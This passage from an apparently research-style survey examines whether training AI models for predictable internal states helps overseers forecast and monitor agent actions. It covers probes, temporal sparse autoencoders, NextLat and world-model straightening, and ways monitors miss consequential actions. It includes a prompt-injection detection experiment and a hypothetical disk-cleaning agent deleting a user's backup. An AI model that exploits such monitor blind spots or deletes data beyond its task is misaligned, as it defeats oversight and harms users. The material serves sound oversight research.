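The table shows how the score depended on the training of the second network, for one robot model on a set of simulated tasks.

| Monitor | Score |
|---|---|
| Detector on the present state | 0.671 |
| Predicted state, trained only to match the later state | 0.493 |
| Predicted state, trained only on failure labels | 0.642 |
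| Predicted state, trained on both | 0.683 |
| Predicted state, trained on both but without the planned actions | 0.520 |
| Alarm from either the detector or the best predictor | 0.701 |

When the network learned only to match later states, the monitor was no more useful than one that never raises an alarm. This is probably because squared error weights every direction in the state equally, while the detector depends on a few of them. Matching later states did help when the researchers combined it with failure labels. An overseer who wants to use a latent dynamics model as a monitor may therefore need examples of the harm to train the dynamics model as well as the probe.

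The predictor also needed the planned actions to beat the detector. Without them it did worse, although both then had the same information about the present, so some of the shortfall must come from the predictor itself. The full predictor was only slightly better than the detector. Across four combinations of robot model and task set, raising an alarm when either one detected trouble improved the score by 0.012 to 0.030 over the detector alone.

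An overseer could also examine the forecaster's internal states instead of running the simulation. *FARM* (2026) describes a monitor that reads failure signals from the internal states of a pretrained robot world model without changing the model.

### Building time into the reader

Developers can also improve the monitor itself and leave the model unchanged, which avoids the drawbacks of training for predictability. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* describes a probe that runs at every token of a model's written reasoning and produces a curve instead of a single score. Features of the curve, such as its trend and how much it fluctuates, separated different future behaviours better than a single score did.

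Other methods build on the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes hidden states in terms of "features", which are directions in the space of hidden states. The autoencoder has a dictionary of many thousands of features and rebuilds each state as a weighted sum of a few, often about 20. Researchers can usually work out what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it, so an overseer gets a short list of labelled features instead of thousands of raw numbers.

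Ordinary sparse autoencoders describe each token's state separately, which suits features that depend on the current word. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that this is a poor fit for language, because successive states have so much in common. In the models they studied, the states at up to 500 earlier tokens could account for as much as 80% of the variance in the current one. Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each state into two parts:

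$$h_t \approx p_t + n_t.$$

An attention module builds the predictable part $p_t$ by combining information from earlier states. A sparse autoencoder then describes the rest, the novel part $n_t$, with a few features. The module uses the present state to decide which earlier states to draw on, so calling $p_t$ "predictable" doesn't mean that anyone could have forecast it. The method shows an overseer how much of a state is old information, but only after the model has computed that state.

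On Gemma-2-2B, Temporal Feature Analysis explained 73% to 79% of the variance in the hidden states, about the same as the best ordinary autoencoder. Lubana and colleagues also separated the slow and fast changes in the hidden states and scored each one's similarity to the features from 0 to 1. The predictable part of Temporal Feature Analysis scored 0.75 for slow changes and 0.18 for fast ones. Ordinary autoencoders scored about 0.35 and 0.54, so they mostly captured the fast changes.

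In stories, the predictable part also stayed similar during an event and changed when a new one began. In conversations, it separated the user's words from the assistant's more cleanly than the ordinary features did. That distinction could matter for oversight, because an agent should treat an instruction from its user differently from one it finds on a web page. But Lubana and colleagues didn't build a monitor, and the method was sometimes hard to train. In a late layer of a Llama model, the novel part dominated and the predictable part explained little.

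Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, instead give each feature a memory of its own. If $a_j^{(t)}$ is the activation of feature $j$ at token $t$, its memory is

$$s_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\, s_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}.$$

The autoencoder rebuilds the hidden state from these memories, and it learns each $\lambda_j$, between 0 and 0.999, to help it do so. With $\lambda_j = 0.9$, about 35% of a memory is left after ten tokens, and with $\lambda_j = 0.99$, about 37% is left after a hundred. Most features were fast and responded to things like a particular word or a piece of code. A few were slow and followed the topic of the text. The slowest 1% revealed the subject of an exam question nearly as well as features the researchers had chosen using the correct answers.

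The table shows the share of variance that each method explained when Luo and colleagues trained them all on the same amount of text.

| Method | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder (BatchTopK) | 93.1% | 72.9% |
| Persistent Sparse Autoencoder | 93.3% | 72.5% |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 91.3% | 62.3% |

Memory therefore barely reduced accuracy, although slow features were harder to label than fast ones. Persistence adds one number per feature, 16,384 in total, while the attention module in Temporal Feature Analysis adds about a billion. Lubana and colleagues had trained their version on twice as much text, which may partly explain why it did better in their tests.

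Luo and colleagues also tested their features on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for an agent in an email or web page. They recorded runs of agents based on Llama-3.3-70B and had a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, read the text. They trained a linear probe to recognise an injection at the point where the suspicious passage ended, then applied the same probe up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and ordinary autoencoders were most accurate at first, but their accuracy fell towards chance at later tokens, while slow features kept a clearer signal.

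Memory alone may not explain this. The slowest of the example features listed for Gemma has $\lambda_j = 0.918$, so its memory halves about every eight tokens and would be gone long before token 350. Unless other features are much slower, the signal must come largely from the same features activating again, which happens because Gemma's hidden states still contain the earlier context. Luo and colleagues suggest that both effects contribute. They trained their probe only at the end of the passage, and one trained at several distances might also have found more signal in the ordinary hidden states.

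The probe was again tested on detecting something that had already happened. All the injected runs were failed attacks, in which the agent didn't do what the attacker wanted. The researchers chose them so that the probe couldn't succeed just by spotting a malicious action, but as a result the test can't show whether slow features predict which agents will obey the attacker. The probe also read Gemma's states, not the agent's.

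Nobody seems to have compared a simple probe on a model trained to look ahead against a reader with memory on an ordinary model. The grid would be a good place to start. A reader with enough memory could probably find the agent's position in the ordinary model by adding up the moves. But it would then be tracking the agent's true position, and if the agent had miscounted its moves, the reader might not detect the error. To predict what the agent will do next, an overseer needs the position the agent is acting on, even when that position is wrong.

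## What does the constraint cost in capability?

Training language models to have predictable states has so far reduced their capability only slightly. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with next-latent prediction (NextLat) was slightly worse at predicting the next token and about as good on standard benchmarks. Small models got much better at puzzles that require planning ahead, and world models whose states followed straighter paths usually planned better too. But most of these constraints were weak, and researchers usually picked the strength that gave the best performance. Nobody has measured how much capability a model would lose under a constraint strong enough to help an overseer.

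### Where a cost or a gain could come from

A predictable state may leave out surprising information that the agent needs. Suppose an unexpected server message shows that someone has locked a folder. If training has penalised the disk-cleaning agent for hard-to-forecast states, its state may omit the lock or take several steps to register it. During reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), the agent may also avoid unfamiliar actions because their results are hard to predict, and so miss better ways to do the job.

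*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the model's internal state collapses to the same value for every input. The state is then perfectly predictable, but the model can only guess each token from its overall frequency, so it would give "the" the same probability after every word. The paper recommends judging a model by its errors in predicting states and tokens together, along with the number of independent directions that its state uses.

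The loss of capability probably also depends on whether the training objective uses the next token to predict the next state. NextLat does, so a surprising token can change the state abruptly without penalty, provided that the change follows from the old state and the token. A straight-line penalty penalizes the same change even when the token justifies it. Overseers mostly need forecasts made without knowing the next token, so training for those will probably reduce capability more.

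Teoh and colleagues give two reasons to expect a gain in capability instead. One is that the model can learn more from each text. Ordinary training shows the model only which token came next. The next hidden state determines a probability for every token that could follow, so it gives the model far more information to learn from.

The other reason is that predicting states discourages shortcuts. In the Path-Star puzzle, a model is given the connections of a star-shaped graph and has to write the path from the centre to a specified end point. During training, it is also given the correct path so far, so it can get almost every step right by looking up the next point on the same arm. Only the choice of arm requires planning, and models trained on the next token alone struggle to learn it. NextLat solved close to 100% of puzzles with two, five and seven arms. The Belief State Transformer, which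 trains one network to read forwards and another to read backwards, began to fail at seven arms.

### NextLat at 1.3 billion parameters

Teoh and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text and measured their perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The table also gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice and word-prediction benchmarks.

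| Training | Perplexity | Average accuracy | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 10.52 | 58.82% | 3.09 |
| NextLat, one step ahead | 10.83 | 58.79% | 3.09 |
| NextLat, two steps ahead | 10.88 | 59.21% | 2.79 |
| Multi-token prediction, one extra token | 10.90 | 58.73% | 2.80 |
| Multi-token prediction, two extra tokens | 11.00 | 58.69% | 2.58 |
| Joint multi-token prediction, one extra token | 11.08 | 58.83% | 3.15 |
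| Joint multi-token prediction, two extra tokens | 11.18 | 58.63% | 2.92 |

One-step NextLat increased loss by $\ln(10.83/10.52) \approx 0.029$ nats per token, the logarithm of the ratio of perplexities, and two-step NextLat increased it by 0.034. This means the model typically gave the correct next token about 3% less probability. Loss rose more for methods that predict extra tokens directly.

Performance didn't drop on every kind of text. On LAMBADA, where the model must use a whole passage to predict a word, two-step NextLat reduced perplexity from 20.26 to 17.83. This fits the idea that NextLat trades a little accuracy on nearby words for a better summary of the preceding text, although the one-step version reduced perplexity only to 19.77.

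The differences in benchmark accuracy are too small to count as a gain or a loss. Two-step NextLat did better than ordinary training on five of the eight benchmarks and worse on the other three. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, NextLat raised scores on a grammar test by 0.83 points in small models trained on 10 million words. With 100 million words, the gap in one comparison was 0.06 points, while repeated runs of the same method differed by up to 1.03 points.

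A rise of 0.03 nats could still matter in larger models. Teoh and colleagues cite evidence that lower perplexity correlates with better performance after fine-tuning. Part of the rise may be avoidable, because changing how the dynamics model scales its inputs substantially improved perplexity in their preliminary experiments.

A follow-up paper, *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (Shi, Pearce and colleagues, 2026), found a benefit in programming. The researchers trained one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and tested them on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Models trained the ordinary way solved 8.77% at the first attempt, compared with 9.21% for multi-token prediction, 10.58% for NextLat and 11.33% for the researchers' own method. Their method adds a second forecaster that predicts a summary of several states at once, without seeing the tokens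 in between. An overseer could use such a forecast, but these models were weak programmers, and the researchers discard the forecaster after training.

Short forecasts add little training time. One-step NextLat ran at the same speed as ordinary training. Predicting two steps ahead slowed training by 10%, and eight steps by 44%, because the dynamics model has to compute its predictions one after another. The Belief State Transformer ran at only 0.89 training steps per second and needed nearly twice as many parameters in training.

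### Gains in planning

NextLat also did much better than ordinary training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Teoh and colleagues trained small 12-layer models on 500,000 problems and tested them on 10,000 others. Models with ordinary training solved 33.1% of the test problems. The table shows the results for models that also learned to predict further ahead.

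| Training | One step | Four steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | 39.2% | 49.7% | 57.3% |
| Joint multi-token prediction | 39.0% | 49.4% | 55.0% |
| NextLat | 54.8% | 57.6% | 58.7% |

Most wrong answers had their error in the third and last equation, where a model that had chosen badly in an earlier one wrote false arithmetic to reach the target. NextLat made this error less often. Its advantage was large when every method looked one step ahead, but at eight steps, multi-token prediction was nearly as good. Much of the gain therefore comes from looking ahead, and predicting states is an efficient way to learn to do that. With one-step forecasts, accuracy reached 50.7% using only the loss on the hidden state and 38.2% using only the loss on the resulting token probabilities.

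In the Manhattan taxi experiment, the researchers tested how models react to surprises by replacing 75% of each model's chosen turns with random legal ones and checking whether it still completed a valid route. The ordinary model did so in 85% of cases, while the NextLat and multi-token prediction models both did so in 95%. So NextLat's more predictable states didn't make the model less able to adapt, probably because its dynamics model receives each unexpected turn as input.

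The NextLat model's states were also much more compact, with an effective dimension of 53 instead of 160. That is an advantage when everything that matters is on a street map, but when a model works on a company's server, the discarded dimensions might hold something an overseer wants to monitor.

### One-sixteenth of the data

Huang and colleagues report that Semantic Tube Prediction, their straight-line penalty, matched ordinary training while using one-sixteenth of the data. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models of one to eight billion parameters on NL-RX-SYNTH, the synthetic dataset for turning English descriptions into search patterns. They made 16 times as many passes through the smaller set, so the method saved data but not computation. The penalty itself adds almost no computation because it reuses states that training already produces.

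Huang and colleagues present this as a violation of scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and computation. One narrow fine-tuning task is weak evidence for such a general claim. The best-known of these laws, from the Chinchilla study, describes training from scratch on large amounts of varied text, which the experiment didn't involve.

Results on the same dataset are some evidence against the worry that straighter states lose unusual information. Some search patterns had an ending that was 35 times rarer than an equivalent one. The penalised model got 68% of the patterns with the rare ending right, compared with 28% after ordinary fine-tuning. It also improved on the common ending, from 29.9% to 88.5%.

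### Straighter world models

Wang and colleagues tested temporal straightening on goals that an agent could reach within 25 steps. The planner adjusted a sequence of actions until the world model predicted a final state close to the goal. It then either carried out the whole plan without new observations or replanned after each stage. The table shows success rates for one type of encoder, trained with and without the straightening loss.

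| Task | Single plan: without | Single plan: with | Replanning: without | Replanning: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 80% | 91% | 91% | 100% |
| U-shaped maze | 44% | 94% | 81% | 100% |
| Medium maze | 72% | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Pushing a block | 70% | 77% | 79% | 85% |

Wang and colleagues' headline gains of 20 to 60 percentage points for single plans are larger because they also include the benefit of adapting the encoder to the task.

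Their analysis of the linear model $z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t$ explains why straightness helps. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how far $A$ is from the identity matrix. The condition number $\kappa$ compares the planning problem's steepest direction with its shallowest, and a high value makes it slow to solve by small adjustments. Over $K$ steps,

$$\kappa \le \kappa(B)^2\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{2(K-1)}.$$

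If $\kappa(B)$ is 1 and the plan has 25 steps, the limit is about 15,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but only 2.6 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. In a perfectly straight model, an action has the same effect on the final state whether it comes early or late, so the planner can correct early actions as easily as late ones.

The benefit was less consistent over longer distances. When the goal was 50 steps away, straightening raised success with replanning from 48% to 99% in the medium maze for an encoder trained from scratch. On the pushing task, it raised that encoder's success from 29% to 33% but lowered success for the encoder in the table from 27% to 24%, which is within the variation between tests.

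Fu and Ning (2026), in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, found similarly mixed results when they added the same kind of loss to LeWorldModel. With one common planner, the success rate rose from 63% to 73% on moving a cube with a robot arm, and from 77% to 97% on moving between two rooms. It fell from 89% to 87% on pushing a block and from 83% to 81% on reaching with a jointed arm, though these drops were again within the variation between tests.

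Fu and Ning argue that straightening ignores how actions shape the state. Their alternative makes the angle between two changes of state match the angle between the actions that caused them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average of } \big[\cos(\Delta z_t, \Delta z_s) - \cos(a_t, a_s)\big]^2,$$

where $\Delta z_t$ is the change of state after action $a_t$. The state keeps going straight while the agent repeats an action and turns when the agent does something different. With the same planner, success on pushing a block rose to 92% and on the cube task to 77%. For oversight, this loss should keep visible the abrupt changes of action that ordinary straightening may hide. It did not help on the reaching task with this planner, probably because the same action moves the arm's tip differently depending on the arm's position. Shell commands have the same problem, since the effect of a deletion depends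 on the folder.

### When the straightest model plans worse

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* that the straightest of three world models was the least successful on the cube task.

| Model | Straightness | Directions holding 95% of the movement | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.69 | 17.0 | 74% |
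| Trained to recover the action | 0.62 | 30.2 | 85% |
| Trained to recover the action and physical state | 0.55 | 32.8 | 87% |

As the middle column shows, LeWorldModel's states changed mainly along a few directions, which can make their paths score as straight without making the states useful. If a state can move only back and forth along a line, each change points either the same way as the last or exactly the opposite way. If it reverses at one step in ten, its average straightness is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, a high score, but a single line can't represent both the position and the rotation of a cube. LeWorldModel showed a milder version of this pattern, with long straight stretches and occasional near-reversals.

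This comparison doesn't show that straightening caused the poor planning. The other two models had extra training signals, and Fu and Ning improved LeWorldModel on the cube task by making it straighter. Straightening can help a given model even if straightness is a bad way to rank different models. Developers who use straightness as a target should also check how many directions the states use, as *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* recommends.

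### How strong were the constraints?

The weights on these penalties ranged from 0.001 to 2, but they multiply losses of different sizes, so comparing them directly means little. The penalties' effects on the states are more informative. With Semantic Tube Prediction at a weight of 0.08, successive changes in the state still differed in direction by about 66° on average, so the constraint was loose. When Nguyen and colleagues tightened the constraint in ControlJEPA, accuracy fell by two-thirds. Tight limits also lowered the reward earned by Eysenbach and colleagues' compressed policies and stopped Premakumar and colleagues' smallest self-modelling networks from learning their task properly.

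Most of the favourable results come from penalty weights that researchers had tuned for performance, so they don't show how much capability is lost under stronger penalties. An exception is the 1.3-billion-parameter NextLat run, where tuning was too expensive. Teoh and colleagues set every penalty weight to 1 instead, and perplexity rose. For Semantic Tube Prediction, the best weight fell from 0.02 in the one-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.01 at three billion and 0.0025 at eight billion. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but if the decline continues, all but very weak penalties will reduce the performance of large models.

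None of these results covers a frontier-size model. The largest model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion parameters, and the largest fine-tuned one had eight billion. The results also don't cover reinforcement learning on long tasks, which Teoh and colleagues leave to future work. The language models learned from fixed text and the world models from fixed recordings, so these experiments could not have shown a loss of capability from reduced exploration.

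The closest thing to a measure of the capability lost to predictability is NextLat's penalty of 0.03 nats per token. NextLat's training also produces a dynamics model whose drafts stay usable for about three to five tokens, but the constraint may contribute less to this forecasting ability than the result suggests. Other researchers have trained draft models on the hidden states of a frozen language model, which leaves the language model's capability unchanged. Teoh and colleagues mention this work but don't compare it with NextLat, so it is unclear how much of the forecasting ability requires changing the model.

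## Can a model have predictable states and still surprise its overseer?

Yes, even if the model isn't deceiving anyone. Its states can be 99% predictable while its next important action is as unpredictable as a coin toss. In experiments, world models trained to predict their own states learned the fixed background of a scene but failed to track the object moving in front of it. Developers can partly fix this, but the present state can't contain what isn't settled yet, such as random choices, new information from the environment and decisions the agent will make later.

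### Ninety-nine fixed numbers and a coin

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent's state consists of 100 numbers, each with a mean of zero and a variance of one across all runs. Ninety-nine of them describe the server and vary between runs but stay fixed within each run. The last number is set to +1 or −1 by a new coin toss at every step. The agent moves the backup if this number is +1 and deletes the backup if it is −1.

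The best forecaster copies the 99 fixed numbers and predicts 0 for the coin. Its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_{t+1} - \hat h_{t+1} \rVert^2 = 99 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot 1 = 1,$$

compared with a total variance of 100. It therefore explains 99% of the variance, but its forecast of the next action has an AUROC of 0.5. Adding another 100 fixed numbers would raise the first figure to 99.5% and leave the second where it was.

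Most safeguards against collapse to a constant state don't penalize these states either. VICReg's penalties are zero because every number varies across runs and no two are correlated. SIGReg requires the numbers to follow a bell curve, but the last number could come from a bell curve too, with its sign setting the action. A straightness penalty would work better in this case, because the coin's reversals are the only changes in the state.

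Scoring each number separately would reveal the coin in this example. In a real network, however, the direction that determines an action usually combines many numbers. If the coin were spread evenly over all 100 numbers, each would look 99% predictable.

### Losing the dot

Training can produce solutions like this on its own. Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, trained small world models on a million short videos of a dot moving around a square. Given the first frame and all the dot's movements, the predictor had to predict the encoder's state for each later frame. They then used a linear probe to test whether the dot's position could be read from the predicted states.

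The researchers added noise to the background. When the noise changed in every frame, the models ignored it and the probe worked well. When the noise stayed fixed within a video, the probe failed, even though the researchers had tuned the training settings separately for each kind and level of noise. An encoder that only copies fixed noise has no prediction error, and since the noise differs between videos, its states also vary as much as VICReg requires.

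In a second experiment, each video had three dots. The known actions steered one dot, another moved at random, and the third stayed still within each video but changed position between videos. The table gives the probe's typical error in a square with sides of length 1.

| Method | Steered dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State prediction with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
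| State prediction with a contrastive loss | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| State prediction with inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstructing the image | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

Training with VICReg made the steered dot harder to find than it was in an untrained network, even though the dot's whole path can be predicted from its starting point and the actions.

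Sobal and colleagues tested only toy videos, but they suggest that a model trained on dashcam recordings might similarly learn background details such as the clouds instead of the traffic. On a company's server, the background would be the folder names, the installed software and the user's account, which stay the same throughout a run but differ between customers.

### Why the objective permits it

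In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) encountered the same failure on DROID, a collection of real robot recordings in which the room, lighting and objects change between episodes. They proved two results that help explain it.

If the encoder represents only the background, which stays fixed within an episode, and the predictor returns its input unchanged, the prediction error is zero. Because backgrounds vary between episodes, the encoder can also map them to whatever distribution a penalty requires, including SIGReg's bell curve. So no safeguard that penalizes only the distribution of single states can rule out this solution.

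The other result concerns the prediction loss. For any encoder, even the best predictor has an expected error of at least

$$\nu = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Var}(z_{t+1} \mid \xi_t, a_t)\big],$$

where $\xi_t$ is the complete situation at step $t$ and tr adds up the variances of all the numbers in the state. This is the part of the next state that would surprise even someone who knew everything about the present and the action. For the background it is zero. For anything subject to chance, such as a slipping object, it is positive, so training has a reason to leave that thing out.

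A robot arm that follows its commands exactly also gives zero loss, and the theorem doesn't say which zero-loss solution training will reach. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training reached the background solution. In all 15 runs with SIGReg and no further repair, the predictions ended up barely depending on the robot's actions. In the runs that lasted more than 50 rounds of training, only 0.8% to 1.6% of the variance in the states arose within an episode, compared with 1% in the 100-number example.

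Counting the independent directions that the states use would not have caught this, although the work on capability costs recommends that check. SIGReg kept the count high in models whose plans were little better than leaving the robot still.

The failure depends on backgrounds that vary. LeWorldModel avoided it in simulations with a fixed camera, but *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (Bui, Pippos and Dayoub, 2026) reproduced it in that model by adding fixed noise. Language models also have some protection, because the next-token loss forces the state to determine the probability of every next token. But other content can still make up most of the state, as it may have in the states that Yuan's straight-line forecasts predicted so well.

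Slow content can be useful. Bui and colleagues used world models to choose among a robot policy's candidate actions by comparing each predicted outcome with the goal. Comparing only the slowest directions of the state raised success from 69.5% to 76.7%, while comparing whole states raised it by 1.3 percentage points. The slow directions still showed where the objects were but contained less information about the robot's gripper, and the tasks were about moving objects. An overseer of the disk-cleaning agent needs to know both whether the backup exists, which is a slow quantity, and what command the agent will use to delete it, which is a fast one.

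### Two repairs

**Inverse dynamics** adds a small network $I$ that must work out from two successive states which action came between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{idm}} = \frac{1}{d_a}\,\lVert I(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t \rVert^2,$$

where $d_a$ is the number of values in an action. If the states contain only the background, and the background doesn't give away the action, this loss can't fall below the variance of the actions. That is 1 after the usual scaling, so with a weight of 50 the background-only solution costs 50. Zhang and colleagues scored plans on a scale from 0% for an arm that doesn't move to 100% for the human expert's path. The term brought the score to 31%. Without it, scores peaked at about 8% during training, then fell below zero.

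The repair needs recorded actions, which are available for an agent whose commands are logged. But it protects only information about things the actions affect. In the three-dot experiment, it recovered the steered dot and lost the stationary one. The fact that a folder holds the only backup could be lost in the same way, because it stays the same until a command destroys the backup. The term also doesn't penalise irrelevant content.

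It also doesn't make actions foreseeable. In the 100-number example, the network $I$ could reach zero loss by reading the coin from $z_t$, yet nobody could have predicted the coin one step earlier.

Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding the model when its states changed over time, a method that needs no action labels. This kept the predictions sensitive to actions, but the resulting plans were no better than standing still.

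**Negatives from the same run** are wrong candidates taken from the same run as the true state. They stop a contrastively trained network from finding the true state just by recognising the run. In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) repeated the dot experiment and added videos of a real pendulum. When the wrong candidates came from other videos, stronger fixed noise raised the probe's error towards that of random guessing, and longer videos didn't help. When the wrong candidates came from the same video, the error stayed close to that of a network trained directly on the correct answers.

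Gulati and Nemenman describe the change in terms of information. The usual method rewards $I(Z_t; \hat Z_t \mid t)$, the information predictions carry about states at a given time. This information includes anything that distinguishes one run from another. The repaired method rewards $I(Z_t; \hat Z_t \mid \text{run})$, the information left once the run is known.

However, errors rose again when the noise lasted about as long as the video, although longer videos reduced this peak. Each run must also cover a wide range of situations, because training on repetitive runs may push apart states that are really the same. The experiments covered only contrastive losses, which neither LeWorldModel nor NextLat uses.

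Another problem for an overseer is that this kind of training does not reward the network for keeping information that stays constant throughout a run, such as a user's instruction never to delete backups. Inverse dynamics would do little to preserve that instruction either. In the three-dot experiment, only image reconstruction kept both the steered and the stationary dot, but it also stored unnecessary visual detail.

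### What the present state can't contain

Suppose these repairs worked perfectly and the agent's state contained everything relevant that existed at that moment. Three kinds of uncertainty would remain.

Language models usually pick each token by random sampling, using a random number from outside the network, so an overseer can learn only the odds of each possible token from the model's hidden state. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) measures the uncertainty of each choice by its entropy, given the tokens so far.

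Accurate probabilities may still be poor at showing which runs will end badly. Suppose that at step 35, half of all runs have a 10% chance of ending in a deletion and the other half have a 30% chance. A forecaster that gives the exact chance for every run has an AUROC of only 0.66, because the riskier half produces 75% of the deletions but also 44% of the harmless runs. An overseer could remove the uncertainty that comes from random sampling by making the model always choose its most probable token, though that may change how well the model works.

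A model with predictable states can still surprise its overseer when its actions depend on what it later learns from the environment. For example, an agent may intend to delete a backup only if the disk is still full after it has removed the old logs. Its state can contain that rule, but not how much space the logs will turn out to occupy. A forecast of the rule would still be a useful warning, provided the monitor can express it.

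**Decisions not yet made.** Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, looked for the points at which language models settle on an answer. They took one written solution to each of 100 multiple-choice questions and restarted the model from every token or sentence. For each likely next token, they sampled 200 continuations and counted the final answers. The mix of answers stayed constant or changed slowly over long stretches, then changed sharply at a few "forking points", sometimes after a single token. Most of the small fluctuations between those points were sampling noise that disappeared with more continuations.

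Before a fork, then, even an ideal forecaster can only give the odds, and overseers can get warning of the actual decision only from the fork onward. Monitors also have to check often. When Bigelow and colleagues restarted one of their two models only every 16 tokens, their method effectively missed the forks. Both models had eight billion parameters and the solutions were fairly short, so forks may be spaced differently in long agent runs.

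A probe can also pick up options that the agent hasn't chosen. *Before the Choice* (2026) discusses evidence that hidden states keep information about correct continuations the model doesn't take. It warns that the model may have worked out where each option leads, but that its state may instead just describe the situation, or the probe may have learned to reconstruct the answer by itself. So a probe that finds "delete the backup" in a state may have detected a possible action rather than a planned one.

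### Agents that change direction

An agent can change course many times during a long task. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether signs of uncertainty during a run predict failure. Five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, answered hard research questions by searching the web, using up to 80 tool calls per attempt. At each step, the researchers recorded the model's stated confidence and several measures based on its token probabilities.

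Stated confidence at the last step separated failures from successes with an average AUROC of 0.85. No signal exceeded 0.60 halfway through an attempt, and every signal was still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through. Combining the signals didn't help. If an overseer had raised an alarm whenever confidence was below 90% at the halfway point, 64% of the alarms would have been right, only slightly more than the 62% of all attempts that failed.

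Li and colleagues attribute this to "path switching", in which an agent drops one line of search and tries another. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 87% of attempts contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers counted only explicit phrases such as "let me try a different approach", which missed about a quarter of the switches that human readers found.

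The timing supports the explanation, since confidence before a switch relates to a path the agent is about to leave. In the five steps before an agent's last switch, the correlation between its confidence and its eventual success was below 0.15. Five steps after the switch, the correlation had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5. The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared only questions of similar difficulty.

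Early signals were more informative on command-line tasks, where AUROC at the halfway point was 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested. Agents switched less on these tasks, possibly because commands change files, which limits what the agent can do next. The disk-cleaning agent's work is closer to these tasks than to web research. Li and colleagues didn't read hidden states, so a probe might detect more than stated confidence does. But the same difficulty would arise whenever the agent hasn't yet chosen its final path.

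For research questions, they recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low. This produced more correct answers than interrupting the agent midway, for the same number of steps. The advice suits only tasks whose mistakes are reversible, because a restart can't bring back a deleted backup.

### Predicting the result instead of the moves

A further problem is that an agent more capable than its overseer may choose actions the overseer can't predict. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A weaker player therefore can't predict them all, but can still predict with great confidence that Deep Blue will win.

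Your confidence that Deep Blue will win doesn't come from forecasting its individual moves. A hypothetical program, RandomBlue, picks each move at random, using the probabilities you would give to Deep Blue's possible moves. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. An unexpected move from Deep Blue suggests that you have missed something good about the move, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

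Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, gives the example of a ride to the airport with a friend who knows the city. The passenger can't predict the turns but can predict that they will reach the airport, because the passenger knows where the friend wants to go and trusts the friend's driving. One commenter replied that this isn't mysterious. A thermostat's owner can predict a room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on.

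The argument doesn't apply in domains simple enough for the weaker player to know the best move already. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that the argument concerns prediction without the help of a machine. A forecaster that reads internal states has that help, and can copy work the agent has already done. Chung and colleagues' forecaster didn't need to be good at Sokoban to predict MuZero's next five moves, because it received MuZero's plan. A small forecaster is in the position of the weaker chess player for moves the agent still has to work out.

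This gives overseers a reason to forecast results, such as "the backup will no longer exist when the run ends", rather than the exact series of commands. But the argument supports confidence only in results that the agent is aiming for. An overseer who knows that the agent's goal is to free disk space can predict that the disk will have space. The loss of the backup would be a side effect, which is hard to predict from the goal alone.

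Overseers can avoid some of this difficulty by predicting an agent's intermediate strategies or what it won't do. According to Arbital, an observer may be surer of an agent's intermediate strategies than of its final goal, because the same strategy can serve many goals. For example, an overseer could forecast whether an agent will try to gain new permissions without knowing what it wants them for. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, also notes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but can be sure that it won't reach out and upset the board. Limiting what an agent can do works the same way. If it has no permission to delete backups, an overseer can rule out many ways they could be lost without predicting the agent's individual commands.

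### Scoring the actions that matter

All these cases call for the same check. Developers should judge training for predictability by how well a forecaster predicts consequential actions, and treat its error on states as a diagnostic. The 100-number agent would score 99% on states and no better than chance on deletions. A test could work as follows:

1. List the actions that would matter, such as deleting data, sending money or changing permissions.
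2. Some fixed number of commands before each such action, record the forecaster's estimate of its probability without telling the forecaster what the agent does in between. Do the same at comparable points in runs where no such action follows.
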